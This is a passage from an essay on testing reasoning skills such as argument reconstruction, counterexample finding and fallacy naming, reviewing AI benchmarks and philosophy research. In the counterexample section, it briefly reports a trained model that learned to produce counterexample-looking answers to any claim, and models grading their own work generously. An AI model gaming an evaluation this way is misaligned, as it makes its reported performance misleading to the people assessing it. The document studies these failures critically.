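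AAR had looked much better on the texts it was designed for. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used it to reconstruct reviewers' criticisms of AI research papers. Every reconstruction was logically valid, and human annotators rated their faithfulness at 4.5 out of 5 on average. That rating isn't on the same scale as a win rate, so we can't compare the two to work out how far AAR's quality fell. But Ryu and colleagues found a reason it did poorly on general arguments. AAR assumes that every argument is deductive and free of fallacies, and it often distorted arguments from evidence to fit that assumption.

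A fallacious argument causes particular trouble, because making it logically valid misrepresents it. One example in the dataset is the argument that if there were no moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about matters such as punishment, and they do disagree, so there are no moral absolutes. This affirms the consequent, and GAAR's reconstruction correctly keeps the fallacy, since GPT-5.2 had inserted it on purpose. But the right reconstruction can depend on who wrote a passage and why. This one ends with the claim that a pluralistic ethics "fits the evidence better", and if a person had written it, a charitable reader might take the whole argument as an inference to the best explanation.

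The faithfulness scores also depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the engine and compared the results, so it may have favoured reconstructions in its own style. A human expert reviewed samples of its work and judged 207 of 209 translations into logic correct, along with 89.5% of the faithfulness verdicts. This suggests that gross errors are rare, but it is weaker evidence about close calls, where a second expert might have disagreed with the first. In the finished dataset, an average argument has eight premises, and a marker can't check the roughly three implicit ones against any sentence in the text.

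### A test with an answer key

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tried to mark reconstructions against a fixed key. They had a model, Qwen3.7-Max, extract arguments from three *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Experts reviewed the arguments and rejected about a third. The rest became questions in which the model being tested sees a passage and either the argument's premises or its conclusion, and has to supply the other. Another model then decides which answers match the key.

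The score is *F1*, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the model's answers that match the key, and *recall* is the share of the key that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the answer key has three premises and a model lists five, two of which match. Its precision is 2/5, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 is 0.50 out of a possible 1.

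Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, but Kierans and colleagues showed that much of the shortfall came from the format. In a follow-up, they told five models how many premises the key contained, and four of them rose from between 0.46 and 0.52 to between 0.60 and 0.68. Scores can rise this way without any better understanding of the passage. In the example above, if the model that listed five premises drops two of its wrong ones, its precision rises to 2/3 and its F1 to 0.67.

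Other changes to the format had similar effects. A short explanation of what counts as an argument raised most models' scores. Asking for only the most likely conclusion raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 0.20. The scoring also marked some correct answers wrong. One answer key listed the conclusion that deception and breaking promises are both wrong even when they cause no pain. Models often split this into two conclusions, and the judge compared each with the whole and gave no credit for either.

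On the questions that asked for a conclusion, models did about as well without the passage as with it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably better without it. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these well-known arguments. A simpler possibility is that the questions include the premises. Someone who has never heard of the experience machine can work out what follows from "if only pleasure mattered, it would be irrational to refuse" and "it is not irrational to refuse". Either way, these questions don't test whether a model can find an argument in a text. Kierans and colleagues didn't remove the passage from the questions that asked for premises, where it would probably matter more.

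The key is open to dispute. The key for one of their sample questions, about the experience machine, has three premises. Two are close to the conditional premise and the refusal premise. The other says that refusing is rational because things like friendship and knowledge are valuable independently of the pleasure they produce. That already implies the conclusion, that pleasure isn't the only thing of intrinsic value, so nobody who doubted the conclusion would grant it. A model that gave only the first two premises would score 0.80, and would arguably have given a better argument than the key.

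A second answer key seems to get the direction of the argument wrong. The passage concerns the principle that we must not use people merely as means without their consent. Many people think it wrong to kill one patient for organs that would save five, but permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. According to the encyclopedia, the principle arguably explains these contrasting reactions. The natural reconstruction starts from the two reactions and ends with the principle as their best explanation. The key instead starts from a right against being used as a means and concludes that we must never use people as means, which almost repeats the premise.

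Kierans and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and are frank about its weaknesses. A single annotator reviewed the key, and no human experts took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be. They also report how well the judge model agreed with a human marker, using Cohen's *κ* (kappa), which corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

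The judge's κ was about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If both markers accepted half of the proposed matches, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and a κ of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on 76%. Small differences between models' scores mean very little when the marker is this unreliable.

### What would a fair key contain?

A better judge would not solve the problem if a text has several correct reconstructions. Betz and Richardson give an example in which the author says that it is unethical to destroy human embryos, because it is wrong to intentionally kill innocent human beings. They offer two reconstructions and call them equally legitimate:

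- Killing innocent human beings is impermissible. A human embryo is an innocent human being. So killing a human embryo is impermissible.
- If killing innocent human beings is wrong, so is killing a human embryo. Killing innocent human beings is wrong. So killing a human embryo is wrong.

The version with the embryo premise is more helpful to a critic because it isolates the claim that most opponents reject. The conditional version commits the author to less, since even someone who thinks embryos are not yet human beings could accept it if they think embryos deserve the same protection. Without knowing more about the author, a marker has no good reason to insist on either version.

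Even so, a marker could fault both versions for dropping the adverb from the text's claim that it is wrong to *intentionally* kill innocent human beings. The omission matters to anyone who thinks it worse to intend a death than to foresee it as a side effect. A text can have several good reconstructions, and a marker can still find definite mistakes in each of them.

One way to get a trustworthy answer key is to start with the argument and write the text from it. Betz and Richardson generated logically valid arguments from templates, then turned them into texts by leaving out premises, adding irrelevant sentences and rephrasing the rest, so they knew which argument each text came from. But these texts are artificial, and knowing the original argument doesn't rule out other legitimate readings of the text, as Betz and Richardson acknowledge.

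Betz and Richardson also score the quality of the argument separately from its fit with the text, which seems right for any answer key. A program can check whether the conclusion follows, whether a premise merely repeats it and whether the argument uses every premise. To assess fit, they ask for the sentences in the text that correspond to the premises and conclusion, and measure how similar the two sets are. This works for stated premises, but it can't determine whether an implicit premise is plausible or agrees with the author's other views, which they list among the method's limitations.

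Cacean (2024), in *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, argues that better instructions or training will not eliminate all disagreement between analysts. Under the principle of charity, analysts choose the reconstruction with the most plausible premises, but how plausible a premise seems depends on what the analyst already knows and believes. Two well-trained analysts working independently will therefore sometimes produce different reconstructions without either making a mistake. The usual measures of agreement treat each item as having one correct answer, so they count such differences as errors.

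Cacean's solution borrows from how the natural sciences treat measurement error. Physicists who measure a length many times get scattered results, and they use the scatter to decide whether two lengths really differ. Cacean suggests treating each analysis as a random draw from those that trained annotators would produce. Cacean's aim is to compare texts, but an examiner could adapt the idea by collecting reconstructions from several experts and accepting any answer within their range. However, a reader who noticed something all the experts had missed would then lose marks.

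Logic tests avoid this danger because a solver accepts any countermodel that works, including one that nobody has thought of before. No program can do the same for faithfulness. An examiner could partly solve the problem by writing a marking key that lists mistakes. For the Singer passage, such a key might accept either version of the conclusion but penalise an answer that attributed to Singer the claim that animals are just like us, or that left out half of the dilemma. Markers would probably agree on such errors far more often than on which reconstruction is best. But two careful readers would both get full marks, even if only one had noticed that "like us" might change its meaning halfway through the argument.

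## Can skill at finding counterexamples be tested?

A counterexample should be easier to mark than a reconstruction, because one good case refutes a general claim no matter how someone found the case. We can put most general claims in the form "whatever meets these conditions has this feature". A counterexample meets the conditions but lacks the feature, so a marker must check two things. Calculation or proof can settle both in mathematics, but in philosophy someone has to judge whether the case lacks the feature, and careful people sometimes disagree.

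### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, inputs that are close enough together give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then no two inputs give the same output, however far apart, and another polynomial map can undo the first one.

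In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to it. The map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it meets the condition. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can recover the input from the output. Readers can check this by hand. For example, putting x = 1, y = −3/2 and z = 13/2 into the last expression gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

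The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was harder. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients all vanish, and Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. Like a countermodel in logic, the map can be checked without trusting whoever found it.

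### Tests with an automatic marker

Computer programs allow the same kind of check. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 faulty programs submitted to programming competitions. The model has to find an input on which each program goes wrong, and a script compares the program's output with that of a correct one. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model tested, succeeded on about 9% of the programs, although, judging by its competition rating, it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Showing o3-mini a correct program barely helped.

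Part of that gap arises because Sinha and colleagues chose programs whose faults were hard to find. They preferred programs that had passed many of the competition's tests and dropped any that failed on random inputs. The models are also nearly two years old. The result still shows that a model can be good at solving problems but poor at finding faults in someone else's solution.

A less careful answer key can blur this distinction. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) presents CounterMath, a benchmark of 1,216 statements from mathematics textbooks about counterexamples. Its main score is for judging the statements true or false, and GPT-4o scored 59.0 out of 100 and OpenAI's o1-preview 60.1. But when GPT-4o compared the models' examples with the textbooks', the strict match rate was 19.7% for GPT-4o and 39.8% for o1-preview. Even that comparison can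 be unfair. If a book refutes "every continuous function is differentiable" with a function that has one sharp corner, a model that offers a curve with corners everywhere is also correct, but its example may not count as a match.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, removed that problem by having a model translate CounterMath into Lean, which accepts any counterexample with a correct proof. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of the resulting 1,058 problems at the first attempt, and a system the researchers trained for the task solved 222. But a model that thinks of the right function and can't write the Lean proof gets no credit. Some of the translations are also wrong, so the paper gives numbers of problems solved instead of percentages.

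A good test also needs some claims that have no counterexample. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) created 4,707 false theorems by deleting a condition from true ones, each with a small program to check proposed counterexamples. One of the researchers reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions and agreed with 173. The group then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate successful counterexamples. Its success rate rose only from 30% to 35%, and when it was given true theorems in the same format, the share it recognised as true fell from 27% to zero, because it had learned to write something that looked like a counterexample to any claim. A test made up entirely of false theorems would have shown only the small improvement. Further training that rewarded only counterexamples that worked raised the success rate to 50% and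 the share of true theorems recognised to 65%.

Even in mathematics, a marker sometimes has to ask what the author of a claim meant. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave recent GPT models 200 open conjectures drawn at random from new papers. The models proposed 70 counterexamples, and only other copies of the same models checked them. Some relied on cases that the conjecture's author had probably meant to exclude, such as a group with one element or a graph with one point. One model labelled its own answer a "literal counterexample". A marker then has to decide whether the conjecture is false or just carelessly worded, so the problem of faithfulness arises here too.

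### Gettier's counterexample to a definition

The best-known counterexample in modern philosophy comes from a three-page paper by the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, attacks the following definition. A person S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes that P; and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it.

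Smith's belief is true, and he has good evidence for it. But Gettier thinks Smith clearly does not *know* that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, because the number of coins in Smith's own pocket makes the belief true, and Smith has never counted them. If Gettier is right, the three conditions are not enough for knowledge.

A marker can check fairly mechanically whether the case meets the definition. Gettier stipulates that the belief is true and that Smith holds it. Whether Smith is justified depends on two principles that Gettier states in advance. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that a person who is justified in believing one thing, and deduces another from it, is justified in believing that too. Anyone who accepts these principles and agrees that Smith's evidence is good must accept that the case meets all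 three conditions.

The verdict that Smith doesn't know, by contrast, doesn't follow from the story by logic alone, and according to the definition under attack he does know. Gettier gives a reason for the verdict, but someone who accepts the definition can admit every fact in that reason and still say that Smith knows, by luck. The argument depends on readers agreeing that this would be odd to say. This is what philosophers call the *method of cases*, which treats our verdicts on particular cases as evidence for or against a general theory.

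### Do people agree about the verdict?

Most philosophers accepted Gettier's verdict. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues suggested that it might be specific to certain cultures, because most of their participants with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds did not share it. However, each of these groups had only 23 people, and later research has mostly contradicted their finding.

In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues tested people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan in their own languages. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home, so he calls a hospital and learns that it has admitted a patient with that name. The patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. The researchers asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital or only feels as if he knows. Across this story and another like it, between 65%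 and 95% of people in each country said that the character didn't really know.

The same group (Machery, Stich and colleagues) later tested the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages for *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*. At 23 of the sites, roughly 70% to 90% of people said that Paul only thought he knew. The exception was a sample of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, too small to support much of a conclusion.

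These majorities depend on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether Paul knew, opinion was split at many sites, and in France and Italy most people said he did. Machery and colleagues point out that people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel certain", and they meant the more detailed question to rule out that reading. That seems a good reason to prefer the detailed question, though spelling out the philosopher's answer as an option may also make people more likely to choose it. The researchers also left out anyone who thought the character's belief unjustified. This makes sense, because for those people the story isn't a case of justified true belief, but it left only 245 of 521 participants in the four-country study.

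*Registered Replication Report*, a larger 2024 study run by many laboratories, tested three stories on 4,724 people in 19 regions. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to credit someone with knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in a Gettier case. The effect is real and widespread, but its size varied from story to story, so a tester would have to establish the answer key separately for each case.

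It is hard to find a group whose verdicts can serve as the answer key. At the 24 sites, people who did best on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Gettier. But more conscientious people were less likely to agree with him, and hardly anyone would take that as evidence that he was wrong. Professional philosophers are the obvious alternative, but the order in which they read cases can influence even their verdicts.

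### Keeping the theory and rejecting the verdict

Suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Critics of utilitarianism say that the theory implies that the surgeon should do it, that doing it would be wrong, and that the theory is therefore false.

A utilitarian can first argue that the killing would not produce the most good, because people would find out and stop going to hospital. The critic can then stipulate that nobody will ever find out. Some utilitarians then accept that the killing would be right, and explain our horror as a habit that serves us well in ordinary life but misleads us in a case this strange. Their critics find this impossible to believe. Both sides may understand the theory and the case perfectly, so marking either wrong would mean taking a side on utilitarianism.

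Brian Weatherson responded to Gettier's own case in the same way. He argued in 2003 that it may be better to keep a simple and largely successful theory of knowledge, and explain why the cases mislead us, than to adopt a complicated one. Few philosophers have followed him, but according to Machery and colleagues, none of the dozens of extra conditions proposed for knowledge won wide acceptance either, and some philosophers concluded that knowledge can't be defined in this way at all.

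Majority opinion is better evidence against some theories than others. If nearly all English speakers refuse to call something a sandwich, a definition that counts it as one is probably wrong. The same argument is much weaker against a moral theory, because most people could be mistaken about what a surgeon is morally allowed to do.

### Language models at the counterexample game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested language models on definitions of 20 ordinary concepts, such as friend, game and lying. A philosopher wrote a simple definition of each. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Five people trained in philosophy or linguistics then judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

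The human raters accepted 32% of the 60 counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between Opus and an individual rater, Opus accepted a counterexample that the human had rejected. This is a reason to distrust benchmarks in which a model marks counterexamples without human raters, especially when it wrote them itself.

The human ratings were not a reliable answer key either. Pairs of raters agreed on 57% to 78% of the items, and their chance-corrected agreement (κ) was only 0.10 to 0.38. Opus agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

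The examples show where the disagreements come from. Opus challenged the definition "a game is an activity done for fun" with a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying it. All five raters accepted this, because the player isn't having fun and poker is plainly a game. Opus challenged a definition of neighbours as people who live in close proximity with a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. The raters rejected that one because two miles can count as close in the countryside, so the definition already covers the case. Another definition of a game excluded children's make-believe that has no fixed rules. Four of the five raters didn't think such play was a game, so they kept the definition and rejected the verdict, as utilitarians do with the surgeon. Opus insisted that it was a game and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists.

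By Opus's own generous marking, 69% of its first counterexamples were good, but no more than 30% of those from the sixth round onwards. In longer runs with a mixture of models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 as the models kept adding exceptions, while Opus's ratings of the definition's accuracy stopped improving after two rounds. Drucker and Mahowald didn't ask people to play the same game, and the history of attempts to define knowledge suggests that people might not do much better over 50 rounds.

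An examiner can still score much of this skill by checking whether the case is possible, whether it meets the definition's conditions and whether it bears on the claim the author actually made. Vague words like "close" will cause some disputes, but most bad counterexamples probably fail for simpler reasons. The examiner can also score verdicts on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the one about poker. For other verdicts, it may be fairest to mark the case and the verdict separately. A student who invented Gettier's story and then argued that Smith does know would get full marks for the story, and the examiner would have to judge the argument on its merits.

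## Does naming fallacies pick out bad arguments?

The name of a fallacy usually describes a pattern, such as citing an authority or attacking an opponent's character, and good arguments often follow the same patterns. Fallacy naming looks easy to mark, because an examiner can show students an argument, ask which fallacy it commits and check the answer against a list. But a student can recognise every pattern on the list without being able to tell whether a particular argument is good.

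### The textbook list

A *formal fallacy* is an argument with a recognisably invalid form. Affirming the consequent, for example, infers p from "if p then q" and q. Someone might argue that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, because a burst pipe may have wet the street. An *informal fallacy* has a fault that logical symbols don't show well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because police arrested her last year for hunting without a licence. This argument is an *ad hominem*, which attacks the person, and her arrest doesn't show that the plan is bad.

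In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the philosopher Charles Hamblin described the usual textbook chapter on the subject as "debased, worn-out and dogmatic". He complained that textbooks repeated a traditional list with almost no connection to modern logic. He reported that nearly all of them defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't.

That definition doesn't fit the textbooks' own lists of fallacies. Most of them include begging the question, which means assuming what one is supposed to prove, but "God exists, so God exists" begs the question and is logically valid. The definition also risks counting good arguments from evidence as fallacies, since hardly any of them are logically valid. *Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?* (Davies, 2012) reports Hamblin's conclusion that "we have no theory of fallacy".

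*Textbook treatments of fallacies* examines six textbooks that have gone through ten or more editions and finds that, about fifty years after Hamblin, their treatment of fallacies had not improved much. A prompt in *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of argumentation tasks for language models, also uses the old definition, describing a fallacy as "a failure in reasoning which renders an argument invalid".

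### Massey's asymmetry

Formal fallacies seem safer, because logic determines which forms are invalid. But Massey's doubts about proving ordinary arguments invalid, which he published in 1975 and 1981, apply to them too, because one argument can have several forms. García, in *Are There Valid Instances of the Fallacy of Affirmation of the Consequent?*, discusses Massey's own example, which runs roughly as follows:

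1. If God created something, God created everything.
2. God created everything.
3. So God created something.

The argument "If God created something, then God created everything; God created everything; therefore, God created something" affirms the consequent. But it is valid, because if God created everything, and there is at least one thing, then God created something.

Massey concluded that there is an asymmetry between proving arguments valid and proving them invalid. To prove an argument valid, we need to find only one valid form that it fits. To prove it invalid from its form, we would have to rule out every valid form in every logical system, including systems nobody has invented yet. (We can still show that an argument is invalid if we happen to know that its premises are true and its conclusion is false.)

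Massey illustrates the danger with the inference "John took a walk by the river, so John took a walk". It is obviously a good inference, but logicians had no standard way to translate it into a valid formal argument until Donald Davidson treated the walk as an event. In his translation, there was an event that was a walk by John and was by the river, so there was an event that was a walk by John.

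García is wrong to reply that every argument with an invalid form is invalid. Every argument with two premises has the invalid form "p; q; so r", and plenty of them are valid. García's better objection is that the argument about God doesn't need its "if" premise, so it is not a genuine case of the fallacy. This suggests that a marker should ask what the arguer was relying on.

*Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, a chapter by the philosopher Trudy Govier, develops this reply. Govier argues that a formal proof of invalidity can succeed if someone has first understood the argument well enough to translate it properly. In one example, from John's Gospel, Jesus says that whoever is of God hears God's words, and that his listeners do not hear them because they are not of God. Taken literally, this denies the antecedent by inferring "not q" from "if p then q" and "not p". A defender could answer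 that Jesus meant *only* those who are of God hear God's words, which would make the argument valid. The verdict depends on the reconstruction, as it does with the experience machine.

Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, finds exceptions to Massey's claim. One is the form "most Xs are Ys, so this X is a Y". Apart from some odd cases, arguments of this form make their conclusions probable but never certain. Bowles accuses Massey of hasty generalisation, for drawing a conclusion about all invalid forms from a few. If the accusation is correct, it is because of the exceptions Bowles found, and calling the mistake "hasty generalisation" adds nothing to the case against Massey.

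### Too strict or too loose

In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) raise an objection, the Fallacy Fork, that also applies to informal fallacies. If we define a fallacy strictly, the arguments that fit are clearly bad, but hardly anyone makes them. If we define it loosely enough to find real examples, many of those examples are reasonable arguments.

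One of their examples is *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the fallacy of concluding that one event caused another because it came first. Suppose someone takes a homeopathic pill and recovers from a cold three days later. On the strict definition, they commit the fallacy if they infer that the pill must have cured them simply because they took it first. Boudry and colleagues doubt that people reason like this, since nobody thinks the pill also caused the next day's sunrise. On the loose definition, they commit the fallacy even if they infer only that the pill *probably* helped, and people do make that inference. But someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom and blames the mushroom is reasoning the same way, and their inference is sensible. We need some biology and chemistry to tell the cases apart. Mushrooms can contain toxins, while homeopathic remedies are too dilute to have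 the claimed effect.

Arguments from ignorance, which treat a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it, show the same problem. Some therapy patients "recovered" memories of satanic cults that sacrificed babies. Sceptics reply that if these sacrifices had happened, somebody would have found bodies. Creationists say that if evolution had happened, we would have found more intermediate fossils. These arguments have the same form, but the sceptics' argument is much stronger.

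Boudry and colleagues explain the difference by asking how likely we would be to find the evidence if the claim were true. Suppose we think a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the evidence would never turn up if it were false. If the evidence would turn up 90% of the time when the claim is true, then finding nothing reduces the probability of the claim to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%.

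If the evidence would turn up only 5% of the time, the same calculation gives about 49%, so finding nothing makes almost no difference. Fossils form so rarely that the absence of any particular one is weak evidence against evolution.

Boudry (2026) describes himself as a "fallacy apostate" in the essay *Why Fallacies Don't Exist (except in textbooks)*. He tried to find clear fallacies in real life but mostly failed, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. He suspects that students who have to find some for an assignment end up lowering their standards.

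Boudry and colleagues use well-chosen examples to argue that strict fallacies are rare, but they don't count how often people commit them. Govier doubted an earlier version of the claim, which pointed to the contrived examples in textbooks, because philosophers may just be lazy about collecting real ones. Steven Novella, writing for the sceptics' site The NESS (2017), accepts that the Fallacy Fork exists but denies that it makes fallacies useless to people who debunk bad arguments.

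Govier also describes a case that, like the argument against moral absolutes, could be read as affirming the consequent or as an inference to the best explanation. Someone predicts an autumn election because governments put out a lot of propaganda in the spring before one, and there has been a lot this spring. People rarely say which kind of argument they mean, so the marker has to decide how strong a conclusion to attribute to them.

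### Walton's critical questions

Douglas Walton, who wrote more about fallacies than anyone else, agreed that most of the well-known ones are misuses of reasonable patterns. Walton called these patterns *argumentation schemes* and gave each a set of *critical questions* for deciding whether a particular use is acceptable. The scheme for expert opinion is:

- E is an expert in subject S.
- E asserts p on the basis of E's knowledge of S.
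- So p.

The critical questions are whether E is an expert in S, and whether E was speaking in a professional capacity when asserting p. An expert who blurts something out while drunk at a party, to use the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, is not. If the answer to both questions is yes, the argument gives us a reason to accept p, although further information could override it. If either answer is no, the argument doesn't give us that reason.

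On Walton's account, the skill worth testing is knowing what to ask about an argument and using the answers to judge it. If an argument cites a climatologist on the climate, a student who writes "appeal to authority" has recognised the scheme but hasn't evaluated the argument. A better student would ask whether the climatologist works on the relevant part of the science and whether other climatologists agree.

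Boudry and colleagues find this unsatisfying. Walton concludes that the error in *post hoc* reasoning is to leap too quickly to a causal conclusion without considering other factors, which they say "leaves almost all the work to be done". They are right that listing critical questions doesn't answer them. But the list is still useful, because some people don't know to ask about a causal mechanism. Their closing proposal is also close to Walton's. When someone brings up an opponent's character, they recommend asking how it bears on the claim, and they would stop using the word "fallacy".

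### How fallacy tests for AI work

Most AI fallacy tests give a model a short text and a list of labels, then count how often it chooses the same label as the annotators. LOGIC, a dataset that Jin and colleagues published in 2022, contains only fallacies, so it can't show whether a model also labels good arguments as fallacies. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) uses LOGIC because its sentences are simple, but acknowledges that it doesn't cover the full range of fallacies. Two benchmarks from 2024, MAFALDA and CoCoLoFa, added a "none" category for texts without a fallacy. CoCoLoFa has eight fallacy types, and its texts are news comments that crowd workers wrote with help from a language model.

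Such tests partly measure familiarity with the labels. In one transcript from ArgBench, a model identified "a classic case of hasty generalization" and then had to work out that this counts as a "faulty generalization". Another model chose "false dilemma" for an argument that offered two extreme options, but the answer key had "appeal to emotion". Govier points out that an argument can do both, but a key with one label per text counts one of those answers as wrong.

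Trained annotators also disagree. In *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two experts marked fallacies of 20 types in social media posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.62 on which passages contained a fallacy and 0.54 when the type also had to match. Several rounds of discussion didn't remove the disagreement. Most of it was about where the fallacies were, and having to name the type lowered agreement only slightly.

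In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) found a similar pattern in a small classifier they trained on CoCoLoFa. In 77% of its errors on fallacious comments, the classifier answered "none" rather than naming the wrong fallacy.

They then asked whether the "none" categories contain good arguments that follow the same scheme as a fallacy, which are the ones a fallacy detector most needs to get right. Annotators found only three in a sample of 183 texts from four benchmarks. The rest included bare opinions, off-topic remarks and arguments with no corresponding fallacy on the list. A model can label these correctly without having to distinguish a good appeal to authority from a bad one.

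Singh and colleagues had a language model write the missing arguments, one for each fallacious text. Each was a good argument on the same topic that used the same scheme and answered the relevant critical question. Three human annotators checked a sample of 72 and approved 67. The table shows how often various models wrongly classified a text as fallacious.

| Model | Benchmark's own "none" texts | Good arguments with a fallacy's scheme |
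|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on CoCoLoFa | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

As a control, Singh and colleagues also had the language model write arguments on the same topics with a different scheme. The trained classifier labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched the new scheme and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It was very good at recognising schemes but poor at judging whether an argument used one properly. The results were similar for the few good arguments that annotators found in the benchmarks themselves. The classifier flagged 7 of the 13 that shared a fallacy's scheme, compared with 21 of 110 other arguments.

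The evidence against the language models is weaker. They had to answer without reasoning first, and the scheme effect was smaller in Sonnet 5 than in Haiku 4.5, a less capable model from the same family. The wording of the question also mattered a lot. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether a text was fallacious, not which fallacy it contained, all three language models flagged the specially written good arguments less often than the benchmark's ordinary comments. The good arguments were more carefully written, which may have helped, but asking for a name also seems likely to have caused many of the false alarms. A good argument that cites a climatologist is an appeal to authority, so that label is a defensible choice when the only other option is "none".

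High accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore decent evidence that a model knows and recognises the listed schemes, but poor evidence that it can detect bad reasoning. A better test would present good and bad arguments with the same scheme and ask which fail and why. The organisers of Touché 2026, a competition for argument-analysis systems, did part of this by choosing 473 non-fallacious texts that each resemble a particular fallacy. The classifier trained on CoCoLoFa flagged 26% of these as fallacious, compared with 16% of the ordinary non-fallacious comments in a similar dataset.

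Such a test would be harder to write for philosophy, because philosophers are often arguing about the answer to the critical question. Some atheists argue that evolution and psychology can explain why people believe in God, and that this undermines the belief. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig dismisses the argument as an "elementary logical fallacy known to every intro-to-philosophy student", by which he means the genetic fallacy of judging a belief by its origins. His answer could well get full marks on a test that asks people to name fallacies.

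But Boudry and colleagues think the atheists are comparing explanations. If natural processes would produce religious experiences whether or not God exists, those experiences are weaker evidence for God. Jong and Visala had argued that the origins of belief in God are irrelevant, because they don't affect any independent grounds for the belief, and without such grounds the belief was already unjustified. Boudry and colleagues answer that believers typically appeal to religious experiences and to intuitions about design, so the causes of those experiences and intuitions matter.

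## Do people who do well on reasoning tests do better philosophy?

Researchers could test this directly by giving a large group of philosophers a logic test, having experts judge their best work without seeing the scores, and checking whether those with higher scores did better work. They have mostly asked easier questions: whether logic courses improve reasoning, whether philosophy students get high test scores, and whether professional philosophers' verdicts on difficult cases are steadier than other people's.

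### Do logic courses improve reasoning?

In a 1986 study, the psychologists Patricia Cheng, Keith Holyoak, Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver tested undergraduates before and after a semester-long logic course. The course included 40 hours of teaching and covered the meaning of "if" and the standard mistakes people make with it. Errors fell by only 3%, which could easily have been chance.

They used the *Wason selection task*. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett describe the usual version in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*. Four cards, each with a letter on the front and a number on the back, show A, B, 4 and 7. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on the front, there is an even number on the back". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Few people get this right, but most easily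 solve a problem with the same logical form, in which every receipt for more than $20 must have a signature on the back. They turn over the receipts for more than $20 and the unsigned ones.

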